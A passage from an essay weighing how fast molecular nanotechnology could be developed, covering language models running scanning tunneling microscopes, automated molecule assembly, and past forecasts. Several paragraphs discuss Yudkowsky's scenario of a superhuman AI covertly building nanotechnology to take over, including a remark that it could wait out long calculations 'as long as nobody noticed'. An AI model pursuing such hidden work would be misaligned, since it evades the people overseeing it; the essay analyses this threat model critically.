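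AI systems have begun to run similar microscopes. Before most STM experiments, an operator has to repair the end of the tip by tapping it on the surface or applying voltage pulses, which can take hours of trial and error. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes giving this job to language models after a human expert had taught them the procedure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol restored a deliberately spoiled tip in 71 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 prepared a second tip in 116 minutes. Neither had human help after starting. A smaller model given the same instructions as Claude failed.

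Even in a successful run, two identical voltage pulses had opposite effects, the first making the tip worse and the second sharpening it. Operators cannot predict which effect a pulse will have. Cheng and colleagues also describe three cases in which something else went wrong:

- **A bent tip.** The researchers bent a tip and did not tell the AI. It tried every procedure it had and then stopped, without working out that the tip was bent. A human expert took over and could not get a good image either.
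- **A dirty surface.** The AI searched for a clean area for 222 minutes and failed. A person then turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software could not do, and the AI finished in 29 minutes.
- **A jammed motor.** The AI noticed that something was wrong but guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and onto the glue around it. After the researchers told it about the jam, it ordered 6,000 steps, which moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. It did eventually complete the task.

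A more capable AI might have diagnosed the jam sooner. The instrument's readings may not have contained enough information for even a very capable AI to identify the bent tip, although it might have suggested photographing the tip. Robots could also turn sample holders and change tips. Removing these practical limits means building equipment as well as improving the AI.

The Oak Ridge system that moves individual molecules shows how slow the work still is. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to choose the voltage, current and speed for pushing carbon monoxide molecules across copper. The system arranged 37 of them in a pattern that makes the copper's electrons behave like those in graphene, but operators had to step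 in and restore the microscope's tip when it changed. The task is much easier than mechanosynthesis because the molecules slide across the metal without forming new covalent bonds.

Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* reports that the construction took about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. That is about 24 operations and 40 minutes for each molecule in the finished pattern. SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough in Nanotechnology Shatters Limits of Precision* (2025) quotes a researcher at Graz University of Technology as saying that a person needs a few minutes to deposit one simple molecule. The tasks differ, but so far automation seems to save labour more than time.

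At one placement a minute with no failures, a single microscope would need 38 years to make the 20 million placements in Drexler's small assembler. A thousand microscopes could do it in two weeks, if the parts could be made separately and joined. Such a laboratory would be expensive but possible. In a comment included by Rintamaki, Mark Friedenbach says that microscopes are slow because large components have to move the tip, and that a nanoscale arm would not have this limit. If so, experiments would become much faster once the first working arm existed, and most of the delay would come before that.

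### Fewer failures or faster thinking

The total time for such a project is roughly

T = N × (d + e)

where N is the number of rounds of design and testing, d is the time to design each version, and e is the time to make and test it. Suppose that a round takes one week of design and three weeks of laboratory work, and that the project needs 100 rounds. It would take nearly eight years. An AI that designed instantly but made just as many mistakes would cut this only to about six. If it also needed just five rounds, it would finish in 15 weeks. The figures are invented, but they show that an AI would gain most by making fewer mistakes, and that thinking faster would help much less.

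Yudkowsky's case is strongest on this point. A superhuman designer could learn more from each result than people do, combine evidence from fields rarely known by the same person, and choose parts with wide safety margins. It would need to understand only one set of reactions and one working design, not all of chemistry. It could also test alternatives in parallel across many laboratories. One reader of the 2023 review added that a quantum calculation lasting days or weeks would be little obstacle to an AI that could wait, as long as nobody noticed.

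Sceptics argue that each failure reveals a problem nobody had thought to calculate. The physicist who wrote the 2023 review pointed out that an AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, whereas laboratory work has to wait for parts, sample preparation and repairs. Much of that work is finding out why the last experiment failed, and his example was a colleague contaminating the samples. He thought the AI would also need a large automated laboratory, which it could not use nanotechnology to build. The essayist who argued against grey goo would add that a free-living replicator needs many unfamiliar parts to work together, which makes success after a few rounds less likely.

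The sceptics have better evidence about the near future. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 produced surprises even with a few atoms on a well-studied surface, and the language models that ran Cheng's microscope often misread a physical problem. But this evidence is a poor guide to what an AI far more capable than any person could do. Some of the surprises were also favourable, such as CBN's tool working much better than its bond energies implied, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's view. The need for several generations is a greater problem for him. If reaching diamond machinery took five generations, and each needed 20 two-week rounds, the development would last almost four years. With three rounds per generation, it would take about seven months. Even seven months would give people much longer to notice unusual laboratory work than the invisible takeover in *AGI Ruin* seems to allow.

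Drexler now gives nanotechnology a smaller part in his thinking about AI. In his 2024 article he writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," and tells readers they can largely set nanotechnology aside for most purposes, because robotics, automated research and greater production capacity lead to the same conclusions.

### Forecasts and how they have done

Proponents have repeatedly expected molecular nanotechnology too soon. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive no later than 2010. The Nanofactory Collaboration thought complex medical nanorobots might be possible "perhaps by the 2020s". Its timeline had mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and large-scale parallel assembly working by 2023, and commercial nanofactories by 2030. The Collaboration had achieved none of the first three by 2023. The first carbon transfers came in 2026, on silicon instead of diamond.

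Other forecasts have been more cautious. Mihail Roco of the US National Science Foundation said in 2006 that nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, written about 2013, the economist Robin Hanson accepted that physical law allows full nanotechnology but guessed that the field had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained, but at a steady pace his figures give 63 to 243 years, which would make the earliest date about 2076.

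| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | No later than 2010 | Wrong |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | 2000s | Parallel assembly by 2023, commercial nanofactories by 2030 | First date missed, second very unlikely |
| Roco | 2006 | Nanorobotics in 10 to 30 years | Open until 2036 |
| Hanson | About 2013 | One to three centuries | Open |
| Physicist behind the 2023 review | 2023 | At least 60 years at the current rate of research, if ever | Open |

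The sceptics have made mistakes too. The physicist who gave the 60-year estimate thought the field was fairly dead, although CBN was already working in it. The critic who reread *Nanosystems* put the chance of even a limited version by 2040 at about 1 per cent. But a sceptic commenting on Jones's post called a 15-year timeline "simply not credible", and more than 15 years have since passed without it being met.

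Proponents blame the slow progress on a lack of money. In a 2008 letter, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle replied to an article by Jones. They called several of the problems he listed well-known "research challenges, not showstoppers" and said there had been "zero years, not 15 years" of intense research on diamond machinery. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment its members contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million from 2008 to 2010. Its timeline assumed ideal funding of $1 million to $5 million a year for the next five years.

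The funding shortage was real, so the missed dates are weaker evidence against the technology itself. The shortage does not improve the forecasts, though, because forecasters have to allow for the chance that nobody will pay. Jones said he would turn down a $50 million development programme but give its proposers $2 million for preliminary studies and ask them to come back in two years. He also thought the field lacked money because few scientists believed it would work, so few applied for grants.

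A detailed development plan now exists. Freitas and Merkle's web page *Nanofactory Roadmap* (2006, since updated) lists a research proposal for a complete diamond nanofactory programme, dated "2008/2025". Two companion surveys of the microscopes and tips it would need are dated 2009/2025 and 2010/2025. The double dates suggest that most of the planning predates modern AI and CBN's experiments. The Nanofactory Collaboration calls the published plan the first known attempt to comprehensively describe an experimental route to a working nanofactory. The plan covers the hard route, so it does not supply the step from proteins to diamond that Jones asked for.

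Rintamaki divides the remaining work into five stages: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. CBN has completed the first and started the second. In 2024 he gave himself three months to repeat the 2003 experiment that moved single silicon atoms by force, and called even this "very, very, very, very ambitious".

The long forecasts don't show what a superhuman AI could do. Hanson extrapolated from the pace of human research. The 60-year estimate assumed the research rate of 2023, and its author considered AI's effects only over the following decade or so, assuming no intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's scenario begins with an AI already far more capable than these forecasts assumed.
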